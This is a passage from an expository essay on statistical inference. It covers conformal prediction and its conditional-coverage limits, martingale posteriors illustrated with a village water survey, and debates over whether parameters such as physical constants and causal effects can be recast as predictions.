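The 95% is also an average over possible sets of held-out patients. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the share of future patients a calibrated predictor covers varies from one calibration to the next, following a beta distribution. If the clinic uses the largest of 19 errors, its interval will cover fewer than 90% of future patients in about one calibration in seven. With 999 held-out patients, the share will almost always be between 93% and 97%.

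### When the misses fall on the same people

Suppose one patient in ten has kidney disease, and the predictor ignores it. Its errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for patients without kidney disease and 15 mmHg for those with it. With many held-out patients, the 90% conformal interval is the prediction plus or minus 9.7 mmHg. It covers 95% of patients without kidney disease and 48% of those with it, or 90% of all patients.

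A rule can reach 90% coverage by always being right for nine patients in ten and always wrong for the tenth. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor whose statements to patients are right 95% of the time overall but never for those under 25. The overall accuracy doesn't help a young patient, who wants conditional coverage, meaning coverage among people with the same features.

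The textbook interval from a linear regression, which predicts a normally distributed outcome from a weighted sum of features, does have exactly 95% coverage at every value of the features, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out. But the model assumes that outcomes vary equally around the prediction for every patient. In the clinic they do not, so the regression interval would also miss 95% coverage for patients with kidney disease.

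If the clinic knows about the problem, it can rank the errors of patients with kidney disease separately. Their 90% interval is then about ±25, compared with about ±8 for the others. Each group needs its own held-out patients, at least nine for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% one. But patients also differ in age, weight, family history and the other drugs they take, and as the clinic groups them by more of these characteristics, a patient soon has nobody else in their group.

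### What no method can guarantee

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that this difficulty has no general solution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, if a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every value of the features, for every possible distribution of patients and outcomes, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value that has zero probability of recurring exactly. This holds for every distribution, however well behaved.

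A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every description of a patient, without a parametric model, must give very wide intervals, because a sample can't rule out a rare exception. Suppose that patients extremely close to age 43.2 and a starting pressure of 151.7 always have a fall of 500 mmHg. If they are rare enough, the clinic's records will almost certainly contain none of them and will look the same as they do now. The method must still cover these patients 95% of the time, so its interval for this description must contain 500 in about 95% of samples. The same argument applies to every other number, so the interval's average length is infinite. A fall of 500 is impossible in practice, but even if falls can only lie between −100 and 150, the average length must be at least 95% of that range.

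The theorem applies only when the guarantee must hold for every distribution and for samples of limited size, and when the features are continuous, so that no two patients match exactly. If the only feature is the presence or absence of kidney disease, ranking patients with and without the disease separately solves the problem. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that the theorem does not limit average coverage, which conformal prediction achieves.

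Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. An ordinary conformal interval with 99.5% coverage meets it, because the interval misses one patient in 200, and even if all the misses fall in one group containing a tenth of the patients, that group still has 95% coverage. Such an interval needs at least 199 held-out patients, and for normal errors it is 43% wider than the 95% interval. They proved that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is this hard to meet because it covers every conceivable group, including groups of people who have nothing in common.

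Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that distribution-free prediction intervals for the effect of a treatment on one person must have infinite expected length, even when there are no features.

### Weaker promises

Recent methods drop one of the theorem's conditions. For instance, the clinic can name its groups in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) describes a method by Gibbs and colleagues that guarantees coverage in each of a finite list of groups, which may overlap. If the clinic lists women, patients over 70 and kidney patients, a woman over 70 with kidney disease would have a guarantee as a member of each group, but not for the combination unless the clinic lists that too.

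Lee and Ren's own method lets the miss rate vary from one neighbourhood of similar patients to another, and limits its overall size. One version limits the root mean square, which gives extra weight to concentrated misses. If a rule misses everybody in a tenth of the neighbourhoods and nobody elsewhere, the average miss rate is 10%, but the root mean square is 32%. A 10% limit on the root mean square rules this out, and allows a miss rate of 100% in at most one neighbourhood in a hundred. The guarantee is exact and needs no assumption about the distribution, but it doesn't tell a patient whether the miss rate is high in his own neighbourhood.

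Other methods assume that similar patients have similar errors, which excludes the rare exception in the impossibility proof. Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out patients who resemble the new one. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under such smoothness assumptions, coverage for a given patient is close to the nominal level with high probability. A smaller neighbourhood contains patients more like the new one, but fewer of them. Even with the best neighbourhood size, the error in coverage shrinks slowly as patients are added, and more slowly with more features. If the distribution of errors changes at a steady rate with the features, halving the error in coverage takes about eight times as many patients with one feature and 4,000 times as many with ten.

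*Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) gives a similar lower bound on coverage at one value of the features, again under local conditions on the outcomes, and does not require an accurate predictor. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes the practical aim as keeping the exact average guarantee while coming close to conditional coverage. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the clinic loses the approximate guarantee for each patient but keeps the exact average guarantee.

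### An average promise or a probability

Conformal prediction meets many of the predictivists' demands. It concerns only observables, has no parameter and no prior, and a client can check it by counting how often its intervals miss. It assumes that the clinic's patients are exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than any of the models in the earlier examples but can still fail. Datta and colleagues describe a predictor calibrated in one place and used in another with a different mix of people. If a hospital where half the patients have kidney disease uses the clinic's 90% interval, coverage falls to 71%, even though each kind of patient responds as before.

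Geisser's complaint about frequentist intervals applies fully here, because the doctor still has no probability that this patient's pressure will fall by at least 10. Datta and colleagues conclude that conformal intervals are useful as a final check on a forecast, but recommend using a probability model instead for beliefs that will be updated or used in later calculations.

Conformal predictive distributions, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2017, partly answer the complaint. The clinic keeps the sign of each held-out error, the actual fall minus the predicted one, and applies Hill's equally probable gaps to these errors. If the predicted fall is 12, the actual fall exceeds 10 when the error is above −2. If 12 of the 19 held-out errors are above −2, the probability of a fall greater than 10 is between 12/20 and 13/20. *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* explains the sense in which such distributions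 are exactly calibrated. If the patients are exchangeable, the actual outcome is equally likely to land at any percentile of its forecast, once a random draw sets its position within a gap.

This kind of calibration still holds only on average over patients. With thousands of held-out patients, the clinic that ignored kidney disease would give anyone with a predicted fall of 12 a 3% chance that their pressure will rise instead. The true chance is 21% for patients with kidney disease and under 1% for those without it.

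A Bayesian who left kidney disease out of her model would make much the same mistake. If she included it, she could give each patient a suitable probability, even with few kidney patients on record if her prior described them well. The impossibility theorems apply to her too. Her probability for one patient depends on assumptions about how patients resemble each other, which the data can't fully check. If those assumptions are wrong, she has no guarantee even on average.

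She can get that guarantee by combining the two methods. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, a conformal method gives the smallest prediction sets on average. It scores each outcome as one divided by the outcome's true probability density given the patient's features. Nobody knows that density, but the Bayesian can substitute her predictive density. She calculates it for the actual outcome of each of the 19 held-out patients and notes the lowest value. Her prediction set for the new patient then includes every outcome with a density at least that high. Even if her model is badly wrong, sets built this way will cover at least 95% of exchangeable patients on average, and if it is nearly right, they will also be nearly as small as possible.

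## Recovering a parameter by simulating the missing observations

A doctor can predict one patient's outcome without using a parameter. Some statisticians now also use predictions to infer a parameter from the data. The idea is easiest to follow in a survey, where the goal is to estimate a total that someone could add up.

### Five hundred households

Suppose a village has 500 households, and the council wants to know how much water they used last year. A surveyor reads the meters of 50 households chosen at random and finds that they used an average of 120 cubic metres each. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the standard deviation between households is known to be 40 cubic metres.

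The village total is an observable, because anyone could read the other 450 meters. The surveyor already knows 6,000 cubic metres of it and only has to predict the rest. With the normal model and a flat prior, the formula for the average of M further concrete cubes applies with M = 450. The 450 unread households should have used 54,000 cubic metres, with a standard deviation of

450 × 40 × √(1/450 + 1/50) = 2,683

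The total is therefore 60,000 ± 5,260. The table shows how the interval changes as the surveyor reads more meters. The last column gives the interval for θ, the mean of the normal distribution in the model, multiplied by 500 to make it comparable with the total.

| Meters read | 95% interval for the village total | 500 times the interval for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 5,260 | ± 5,540 |
| 250 | ± 1,750 | ± 2,480 |
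| 450 | ± 580 | ± 1,850 |
| 500 | 0 | ± 1,750 |

Once the surveyor has read every meter, the total is known exactly, but the parameter is still uncertain because, in the model, even a complete census is a sample from an infinite population of households. A council that wants to bill the village for last year's water does not need the last column.

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker trace the Bayesian treatment of finite populations to Harry Roberts in 1965 and Ericson in 1969. Geisser took it up in the early 1980s. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) describes the modern computation. It works like the Stan manual's simulation for the next bulb, except that the statistician draws a value for every household not in the sample and adds these values to the observed ones.

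Many survey statisticians would object that the answer depends on a model of households. They prefer to derive the uncertainty from the surveyor's random choice of whom to visit. Their best-known formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each response by that household's chance of selection. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* notes that this formula does not emerge naturally from the Bayesian calculation. The difference matters if the surveyor visits large houses more often than small ones, because the Horvitz–Thompson formula corrects for this automatically, whereas a Bayesian has to include house size in the model.

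### A village without end

With 50 meters read, the interval for the average use per household is ±10.5 cubic metres in a village of 500 households and ±11.0 in a town of 5,000. In an infinite population it is ±11.1, which is the interval for θ. The interval widens as the population grows because the households already read make up a smaller share of it, whereas the interval for the average of M further cubes narrowed towards its limit as M grew.

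Fong, Holmes and Walker argue from cases like this that, in general, uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about missing observations. Somebody who had seen the whole population could calculate the parameter exactly, so a Bayesian only needs a probability distribution for the unseen part. A prior on θ produces the right uncertainty but does not show where it comes from.

A theorem that the American probabilist Joseph Doob proved in 1949 supports this approach. If we draw a value of θ from the prior and then generate an endless sequence of observations from the model with that value, the posterior mean of θ, updated after each observation, converges to the value we drew. This holds provided that different values of θ produce different distributions of data.

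A statistician can therefore draw a value from a posterior distribution in two ways. She can draw θ directly, or she can simulate the missing observations from successive predictive distributions and calculate the posterior mean from the completed record. Both methods give values with exactly the same distribution. De Finetti derived the prior from a judgement of exchangeability, and Doob's theorem shows how to recover the posterior from the predictions.

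### Ten observations and a thousand more

Fong, Holmes and Walker demonstrate this with a normal model whose standard deviation is 1. The prior for the mean is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They generated ten observations with a true mean of 2. The posterior mean is the sum of the observations divided by 11, which came to 1.84, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√11, or 0.30.

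The simulation, which they call predictive resampling, has four steps.

1. Draw an eleventh observation from the predictive distribution, which is normal with mean 1.84 and variance 1 + 1/11. Suppose it is 3.04.
2. Treat this value as real data and update. The posterior mean moves by a twelfth of the surprise, from 1.84 to 1.94.
3. Draw a twelfth observation from the new predictive distribution, which is centred on 1.94, update again, and continue to 1,000 simulated values.
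4. Record the final posterior mean, then go back to the ten real observations and start another run.

Within each run, the posterior mean fluctuates at first and then settles, because each new simulated value has less effect than the one before. Different runs settle at different values. These final values have a standard deviation of 0.300, compared with 0.302 for the exact posterior, and the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. The first eleven simulated values account for half of the variance, and the first hundred account for 90%.

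The updating in step 2 is essential because if the statistician drew all the values from the first predictive distribution, every run would settle at 1.84 and there would be no uncertainty. The simulated values show how much the conclusion could still change with more data, but they add no information about the true mean.

The method also differs from the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples without updating. A frequentist uses the bootstrap to generate new samples of ten and see how an estimate would vary if the experiment were repeated, while the Bayesian keeps the ten observations fixed and simulates those that might follow.

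### Choosing the rule instead of the prior

In the normal example, the predictive distributions came from a model and a prior, so the simulation only reproduced a posterior that a formula gives more quickly. Fong, Holmes and Walker propose choosing the sequence of predictive distributions directly, without a prior. They call the resulting distribution for the quantity of interest the martingale posterior.

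The quantity of interest can be anything the statistician can calculate from a complete population, such as median water use, whether or not it appears in a formula for the distribution. Because the runs don't depend on one another, a computer can do them all at once. Conventional posterior simulation usually produces each draw from the one before, which is slow for large models.

The simplest rule is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. The next household's use is equally likely to be any of the 50 recorded values. After each draw, the surveyor adds a copy of the drawn value to the record, so this is a Pólya urn that starts with 50 balls. If she stops at 500 households, the spread of the simulated totals gives an interval of about ±5,160, close to the ±5,260 from the normal model, though she has assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution. If she never stopped,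 each recorded value would end up with a random share of the population. She can draw these shares directly by cutting a stick at 49 random points and using the lengths of the 50 pieces.

A rule that can only repeat past values does badly in small samples. In *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, Yung, Lee and Fong (2025) drew seven observations from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 10.8. The Bayesian bootstrap put most of its probability for that percentile on the largest observation, which was near 10. The 95th percentile of the simulated population is the largest observation whenever that observation makes up more than 5% of the population, which happens in 74% of runs with seven observations. No run can give a value above the largest observation, so the true value got zero probability.

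The repair mixes the recorded values with a fitted model. After i observations, the model gets a weight of c/(c + i) and the recorded values get the rest. With c = 7, the model has half the weight after seven observations and 1% after about 700. The model fills the gaps while data are scarce, and any error in it matters less as observations accumulate.

Parametric rules work too, including the plug-in distribution that was too narrow for forecasting a single light bulb. Suppose a statistician starts from the average of ten observations, draws the next from a normal distribution centred on that average with a standard deviation of 1, updates the average, and continues. Across many runs, the final averages have a standard deviation of 0.308, compared with 0.316 for the Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. Each draw leaves out the uncertainty about the mean, but updating the average after each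 draw restores nearly all of it.

### Why the forecasts must not drift

Not every sequence of predictive distributions leads to a usable answer. If the surveyor always forecast one cubic metre more than the average so far, the average would rise by about 4.6 cubic metres every time the simulated population grew a hundredfold, and it would never converge.

Fong, Holmes and Walker therefore require that the predictive distributions converge and that their limit equal, on average, the predictive distribution computed from the real data. The second requirement keeps the simulation from adding information, since that distribution is already supposed to be the best summary of the data.

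Both conditions hold if the sequence is a martingale, the mathematical name for a fair game, in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next round equals his current fortune. Here, the probability that the rule gives to any event after the next simulated observation must, on average, equal the probability it gives now. Another theorem of Doob's then guarantees convergence, and every later observation has the same distribution as the next one, given the data so far.

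This is weaker than exchangeability. A rule that is not exchangeable can give a different posterior if the surveyor shuffles the questionnaires, even though the order of her visits is irrelevant. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) notes that exchangeable rules are hard to construct outside a few well-known cases, and offers a regression rule whose posterior mean, at least, does not depend on the order.

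Another limitation of the martingale condition is that, for seeds, it constrains only the mean of the long-run share of successes. Forecasters who agree about the next trial can still disagree about the next two, as Savage told Popper. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that a martingale posterior determines all such forecasts only if the whole distribution of the long-run share is specified.

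In other ways the condition is too strict. A common forecasting method places a small bell curve over each past value and averages the curves. Values drawn from this average are slightly more spread out than the data, so the forecast widens a little at each step, and the sequence is not a martingale. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, allow such rules. They require only that the forecasts for the next observation and the one after it differ by amounts that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The observations then behave, in the long run, like an exchangeable sequence. Their condition admits a version of the random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

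*TabMGP* (2025), which uses a pre-trained neural network as the prediction rule, calls "martingale posterior" something of a misnomer because any rule whose forecasts converge yields a distribution for the parameter, even if it is not a martingale.

Convergence alone does not make the posterior accurate, though. In *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, Frazier and Wang (2026) dropped the martingale condition and studied rules with a shrinking bias. If each forecast exceeds the running average by one standard error of that average, the sequence converges to a value about two of the original standard errors too high, however much real data there was at the start. In a simulation with a bias that shrank at this rate, Frazier and Wang found that the posterior existed but missed the observed mean and variance altogether.

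An approximate martingale can still work well when it stays close to a Bayesian rule. In *Variational predictive resampling*, Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) began with a quick approximation to the posterior that treats the parameters as independent. This approximation makes the posterior too narrow, but its forecasts are often accurate. By simulating missing observations from those forecasts, they recovered most of the dependence between parameters that the approximation had left out. For a normal model with several related means, they proved that the posterior obtained by simulation converges to the true posterior as the sample grows, while the direct approximation does not.

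### When the rule is wrong

A statistician who drops the prior still has to choose a predictive rule, and the rest of the inference depends on it. Battaglia and colleagues call this "the central modelling choice". Fong, Holmes and Walker accept that it is subjective, but consider it no more so than choosing a model in ordinary statistics. Like the rules for seeds, the chosen rule may also imply a hidden prior, and Fortini and Petrone think that uncovering it matters in practice.

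In the household survey, the rule determines the width of the posterior. For an infinite population, the variance of the simulated averages is the variance the rule gives to a single household, divided by 50. If the rule simulates households with only half the true variance, the interval is ±7.8 cubic metres instead of ±11.1, and it covers the true mean 83% of the time instead of 95%.

Frazier and Wang tested this on samples of 100, 200 and 500 observations, with 500 repetitions of each. Their rule drew the missing observations from a normal distribution. When the variance of that distribution equaled the sample variance, the 95% intervals covered the true mean in 92% to 95% of repetitions. When it was half the sample variance, coverage fell to between 70% and 75%. When it was twice the sample variance, the intervals covered the mean in every repetition.

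The shape of the distribution mattered much less for the mean. With skewed data and a normal rule of the right variance, coverage was still about 94% to 96%, because the shape affects the mean only through the average of the simulated values. Shape matters more for the median. The skewed distribution has a mean of 1 and a median of 0.84, but a normal rule simulates a symmetric population, whose median is also 1. With more data, the posterior for the median concentrates on the wrong value, and its coverage falls towards zero.

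In *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) propose fixing this by starting batches of runs from bootstrap samples, drawn from the data with replacement, instead of starting every run from the real data. The final values then vary with both the simulated future and the resampled past. Even if the rule produces too little variation in the simulated future, the variation from resampling is about as large as the true uncertainty.

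In their test on a normal mean, the rule gave half the correct variance. Over 200 simulated data sets at each sample size, the ordinary method covered the mean 77% to 86% of the time, and the bagged method 97% to 99.5%. Both used 1,000 runs, so bagging required no extra simulation.

They also tried a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The rule assumed equal error variances, but the true variance was five times as large for about a third of the observations. The table gives the coverage and average length of 95% intervals for the 50 nonzero coefficients over 80 simulated data sets.

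| | Coverage, rule wrong | Length | Coverage, rule right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale posterior | 78.5% | 0.72 | 90.5% | 0.72 |
| Ordinary Bayesian posterior | 78.7% | 0.73 | 90.5% | 0.73 |
| Bagged martingale posterior | 92.4% | 2.84 | 91.4% | 2.77 |

The ordinary Bayesian posterior fails as badly as the simulated one, so the mistaken assumption causes the failure, not the simulation. The bagged intervals have better coverage but are four times as long. When the rule is right, that extra length improves coverage by less than one percentage point. Bagging looks better with a starting estimate designed for problems where most coefficients are zero. With the wrong rule, it raised coverage from 70.2% to 94.7% and made the intervals two and a half times as long.

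In theory, for a large sample and a correct rule, the bagged interval is about 41% longer than it needs to be, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A statistician who trusts the rule should not accept the extra length, but one who has little idea whether the rule is right may prefer a long interval to a misleading one.

Frazier and Wang suggest first checking the rule by comparing data simulated from it with the observed data. This check should appeal to predictivists because it involves only observables. If a surveyor's rule gives households a standard deviation of 28 when the standard deviation in her sample is 40, she will notice at once. She is less likely to notice if the rule misjudges the few households with the highest use, because a sample of 50 meters includes little data on them.

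### Two targets or one?

Doob's theorem lets a predictivist give a full posterior distribution for a parameter while treating the parameter only as a summary of observations. This answers one complaint against predictivism, that it has nothing to offer people who want to know about a parameter. The approach also fits Geisser's late concession that a parameter is real when it is the limit of some statistic.

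But the theorem can also be used to defend inference about parameters. When the predictive distributions come from a model and a prior, simulating the endless population and computing θ from it is equivalent to drawing θ from its posterior, so the simulation can be seen as a roundabout way of inferring θ. Fong, Holmes and Walker are closer to this view than their method suggests, because they build predictive distributions to learn about parameters rather than to forecast, and they assume that the data come from a true, unknown distribution.

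The infinite population is no more observable than θ, so de Finetti's objection to bets on a parameter applies equally to bets on the average of infinitely many households. His argument supports predictions about the village of 500, and perhaps a town of 5,000, but it doesn't extend to the infinite limit, where the parameter appears.

The two targets therefore coincide in the limit, and the practical disagreement is about whether the limit is the quantity of interest. It isn't for a council that wants to know last year's water use. In the table for the village, with 450 meters read, the interval for θ is about three times as wide as the one for the total, so using it would overstate the council's uncertainty. If the council is planning a reservoir, last year's use by the 500 households is only a sample of what matters, and θ may be a reasonable stand-in for future years. A predictivist would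 rather forecast those years directly, which would also force her to consider whether they will resemble the last one.

Some parameters also cannot be learned from any number of observations. Suppose all the village's water meters came from one faulty batch and read too high by the same unknown percentage. Endless readings would determine the average reading but not the average amount of water used. A Bayesian with a prior for the fault has a posterior for the true average, but some of its width remains however many meters the surveyor reads. Doob's theorem does not cover this case, because different combinations of use and fault produce the same readings. Simulating more readings therefore cannot reproduce the posterior.

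A predictivist can reply that the missing observation is a reading from an accurate meter, which somebody could in principle install. That reply is fair here, but it changes what counts as missing. Fong, Holmes and Walker do something similar for grouped data, such as patients within hospitals, where each group has its own parameter. The missing quantities then include the group parameters, which nobody has observed. Each parameter can in turn be treated as an average over infinitely many patients in its hospital, but the list of missing observations then depends on the model, which the statistician has to choose before she can simulate anything.

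## Physical constants and causal effects: when the parameter is what is wanted

The water surveyor could recover a parameter by simulating unread meters because that parameter summarised many observations of one kind. The hardest cases for predictivism are quantities that scientists want but that either summarise no single kind of observation, such as the constants of physics, or can never be observed, such as the effect of a pill on one person.

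Some predictivists think prediction can handle even physical constants and causal effects. Leo Egidi, in *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, wrote that every objective of statistical inference could be restated as a prediction, and asked readers for a counterexample. The claim is partly a matter of terminology. Egidi allows predictions about existing observations as well as future ones, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) notes that what statisticians call inference is usually what machine-learning researchers call prediction. The claim is interesting only if the restated question is about something observable, so that the answer could turn out to be wrong.

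### One constant, many experiments

In Newton's law of gravitation, the attraction between two masses is G times their product, divided by the square of the distance between them. Physicists estimate G by hanging a bar with a small weight at each end from a fine wire, bringing heavy lead balls close to the weights, and measuring how far the wire twists.

Physicists want to know G, rather than just the next twist of a torsion balance, because G also helps predict the results of quite different experiments. Examples include how far a mountain will pull a plumb line sideways and how long a pebble would take to orbit a lead ball in empty space. Just above the surface, the pebble would take about 59 minutes, whatever the size of the ball. If G were 1% larger, it would take about 17 seconds less.

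De Finetti's theorem derives parameters from exchangeable observations, but it does not produce a parameter like the gravitational constant G. G is not the long-run average of torsion-balance twists, plumb-line deflections or orbital measurements. Each experiment has its own predictive distribution, and none of these distributions defines G.

A predictivist can still, in principle, write one joint distribution for all the experiments, with G averaged out. In that distribution, a larger twist than expected shortens the predicted period of the pebble's orbit, and G is only a compact way of recording how the result of each experiment changes the predictions for the others. But the list of possible experiments is endless, and nobody could write the joint distribution without using Newton's law and G.

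Geisser more simply counted the measurement of any physical constant as prediction, for the same reason that he called the speed of light potentially observable. One of Egidi's readers objected that most measurements rest on theories whose assumptions observation often can't verify. The same is true of blood pressure, which a doctor infers from sounds in an artery under an inflated cuff. If blood pressure is observable, the gravitational constant G has a fair claim to be observable too. What counts as observable also depends on convention. Since 1983 the definition of the metre has fixed the speed of light at an exact value, so an experiment that once measured that speed now measures a length.

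This answer deals with the counterexample but weakens the thesis. If a quantity is observable whenever somebody can measure it with error, an ordinary confidence interval for G is already an inference about an observable, and predictivism gives the physicist no reason to change it. Another of Egidi's readers joked that every question can be reframed as the prediction of its answer. The physicist could reframe her interval as a forecast of what better instruments will show, but that would add no information.

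Forecasting a particular laboratory's result is still useful. Published values of G have differed by several times their stated errors, so a realistic interval for the next laboratory's result would be much wider than the interval each laboratory reports for G. A physicist can use the wider interval to judge how far to trust one measurement, but she still wants to know the constant.

The thesis now holds only as a warning about parameters that merely resemble physical constants. One rough test is how many different kinds of experiment a parameter helps to predict. The gravitational constant G helps to predict many, whereas the failure rate in an exponential model fitted to bulbs that wear out helps to predict only the failures of similar bulbs over a similar range of ages.

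### Thirty colonies on a plate

A microbiologist wants to know how many bacteria are in a tube. There are too many to count, so she dilutes the liquid repeatedly until a plate receives one ten-thousandth of the original contents. Each bacterium on the plate grows into a visible colony, and she counts 30. The tube therefore held about 300,000.

One of Egidi's readers gave this as a case where the natural goal is a parameter. The reader models the plate count as Poisson, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean λ/10,000, where λ is the starting number. With a flat prior on λ, the 95% credible interval is about 211,000 to 428,000.

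Another plate from the same diluted liquid would probably show between 17 and 48 colonies, but the microbiologist has no interest in that prediction. A second reader pointed out that somebody could have counted the original bacteria, although nobody did, so it makes sense to predict that count. The starting number is therefore an observable as well as a parameter that indexes the model for the plate. Predicting it is an example of Geisser's retrodiction, which predictivism can handle without difficulty.

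Suppose instead that the tube came from a lake, and λ is the average number of bacteria in tubes filled there. The number in this tube would typically differ from λ by about 550. That is negligible compared with the posterior standard deviation of 56,000, so the same interval works for both λ and the number in this tube.

Thinking about an actual count also exposes the assumption that each colony grows from a single bacterium. If the bacteria stick together in pairs, each colony grows from two and the tube held about 600,000. More plates would not reveal this, because their counts would still fit the Poisson model. Asking what she would see under a microscope gives a microbiologist a reason to consider clumping that she may not have if she asks only for λ.

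### Carrying a parameter to a new setting

Gelman replied to Egidi that parameters can matter even to someone who cares only about prediction, because they can carry over to new settings in a way that purely empirical forecasts cannot.

Suppose a hospital has given many patients a single dose of a drug. The level in the blood is 2 milligrams per litre just after the dose and 1 milligram per litre twelve hours later. The hospital can use these records, without any theory, to forecast the twelve-hour level for the next patient who takes a single dose. Now the doctors plan to repeat the dose every twelve hours and want to know the level just before the tenth dose. Nobody has yet had a second dose, so the hospital has no patients exchangeable with the new ones.

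If the body removes half the drug every twelve hours, whatever the level, the doctors can calculate the level before each later dose. It is 1 just before the second dose, which raises it to 3. It then falls to 1.5 before the third dose, 1.75 before the fourth, and almost exactly 2 before the tenth. By then the level twelve hours after a dose has almost doubled, although the half-life is the same.

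A predictivist can express the same assumption without a parameter, by saying that the level twelve hours from now will be half the level now. The doctors can check this forecast about observables after the second dose. But they need some assumption about what stays the same, and the records of single doses can't fully justify it. A parameter carries over only as far as the theory behind it is right. At higher levels, the enzymes that remove the drug may be unable to keep up, as happens with alcohol, and the level would then rise above 2.

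Many important forecasts are about conditions different from those under which the data were collected. In a comment printed with Breiman (2001), *Statistical Modeling*, David Cox gave the example of using data collected under current practice to predict how many fewer Americans would get cancer if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%.

A small change in conditions can make an empirical forecast much less accurate. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) used a random forest to distinguish 52 men with prostate cancer from 50 healthy men using the activity of 6,033 genes. When he divided the men at random, trained the forest on half of them and tested it on the rest, it misclassified one man in 51. When he trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on the others, it misclassified 12. Efron suspects that the study enrolled the men in that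 order and that its methods changed slightly over time. The random division made the two halves exchangeable, so the first test could not detect any such change.

A conventional regression did better in another of Efron's examples, predicting deaths among very sick newborn babies. Its error rate rose only from 20% to 22% when he applied it to the following year's babies. Because the two examples use different data, they don't show that models with a few strong predictors generally stay accurate longer, and Efron offers this only as a conjecture.

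### When the false model forecasts better

The model that forecasts best is not always the true one, so scientists cannot rely on prediction alone for explanation. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why by splitting the average squared error of a forecast into three parts: the scatter of single outcomes, the squared bias from using the wrong model, and the error from estimating the model with limited data. A simpler model can be biased and still forecast better than the true one, because it has less to estimate.

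Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg more than a placebo, and a trial gives each to 50 patients, with a standard deviation between patients of 10 mmHg. The true model uses a separate average for each group, and its expected squared error for a new patient is 100 + 100/50 = 102. A false model in which the drug and placebo have the same effect uses one average for all 100 patients and forecasts better, with an expected squared error of 100 + 100/100 + 0.5² = 101.25, where the last term is the squared bias.

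By Shmueli's general condition for regression models, leaving out a single variable improves forecasts on average when its true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. That is the case here, with an effect of 1 and a standard error of 2. With 1,000 patients in each group, the true model forecasts better, but its expected squared error is only slightly lower, at 100.1 against 100.3. Including an effect that could matter to a health ministry barely improves forecasts for single patients.

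Efron makes the same point about estimates. With 25 observations from a normal distribution, the median's squared error as an estimate of the mean is 57% larger than the sample average's. As a forecast of the next observation, the median is only 2% worse, because most of the error comes from the random variation in that observation.

A Bayesian doesn't have to choose between the two models of the drug. If her prior for the effect is normal, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, she halves the observed difference, and her expected error is 101.3. That is almost as low as the false model's error, and she doesn't have to claim that the drug does nothing. So predictivists have a method that handles the example, but they still can't infer from accurate forecasts that they have found the right mechanism.

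Breiman, who wanted statisticians to judge models by their forecasts, pointed out that many models can predict almost equally well yet differ on which variables matter. He named this effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same facts. With 30 possible variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the smallest. Efron found the same effect in a random forest trained on gene data. He deleted the 348 genes it had used and trained it again, and this time it made no mistakes, using another 364 genes. When he deleted those as well, it made one mistake.

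Breiman advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method works. *The Two Cultures*, a reply written about twenty years later, objects that this treats one part of science as the whole. Other researchers use prediction to estimate parameters. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine a small set of real measurements with a machine-learning system's predictions to calculate confidence intervals for means and regression coefficients. The intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, and good predictions make them shorter. In applications from astronomy to ecology, predictions are used to estimate the parameter, whereas Geisser used parameters to make predictions.

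Failed forecasts are more informative than successful ones, but they don't identify the mechanism either. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that a model that predicts badly has probably missed something, and cites Uranus and Neptune, which seemed to stray from their predicted paths. It credits the discovery of Pluto with explaining why, but Pluto is far too light to have moved them. The discrepancies disappeared when astronomers recalculated the orbits with a better estimate of Neptune's mass, a parameter measured in a different setting, from the planet's pull on the Voyager 2 spacecraft.

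Accurate forecasts are not enough to connect data to mechanisms. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles, one for inferring causal connections from correlations and one for inferring the absence of causal connections from the absence of correlations. Forecasts can test a causal claim most directly when somebody intervenes, because two models that give the same predictions for what usually happens may give different predictions for what happens under the intervention.

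### Two outcomes for one headache

Suppose someone with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin. The effect of the aspirin on this headache is the difference between how long the headache would last with it and how long it would last without it, and only one of these outcomes will happen.

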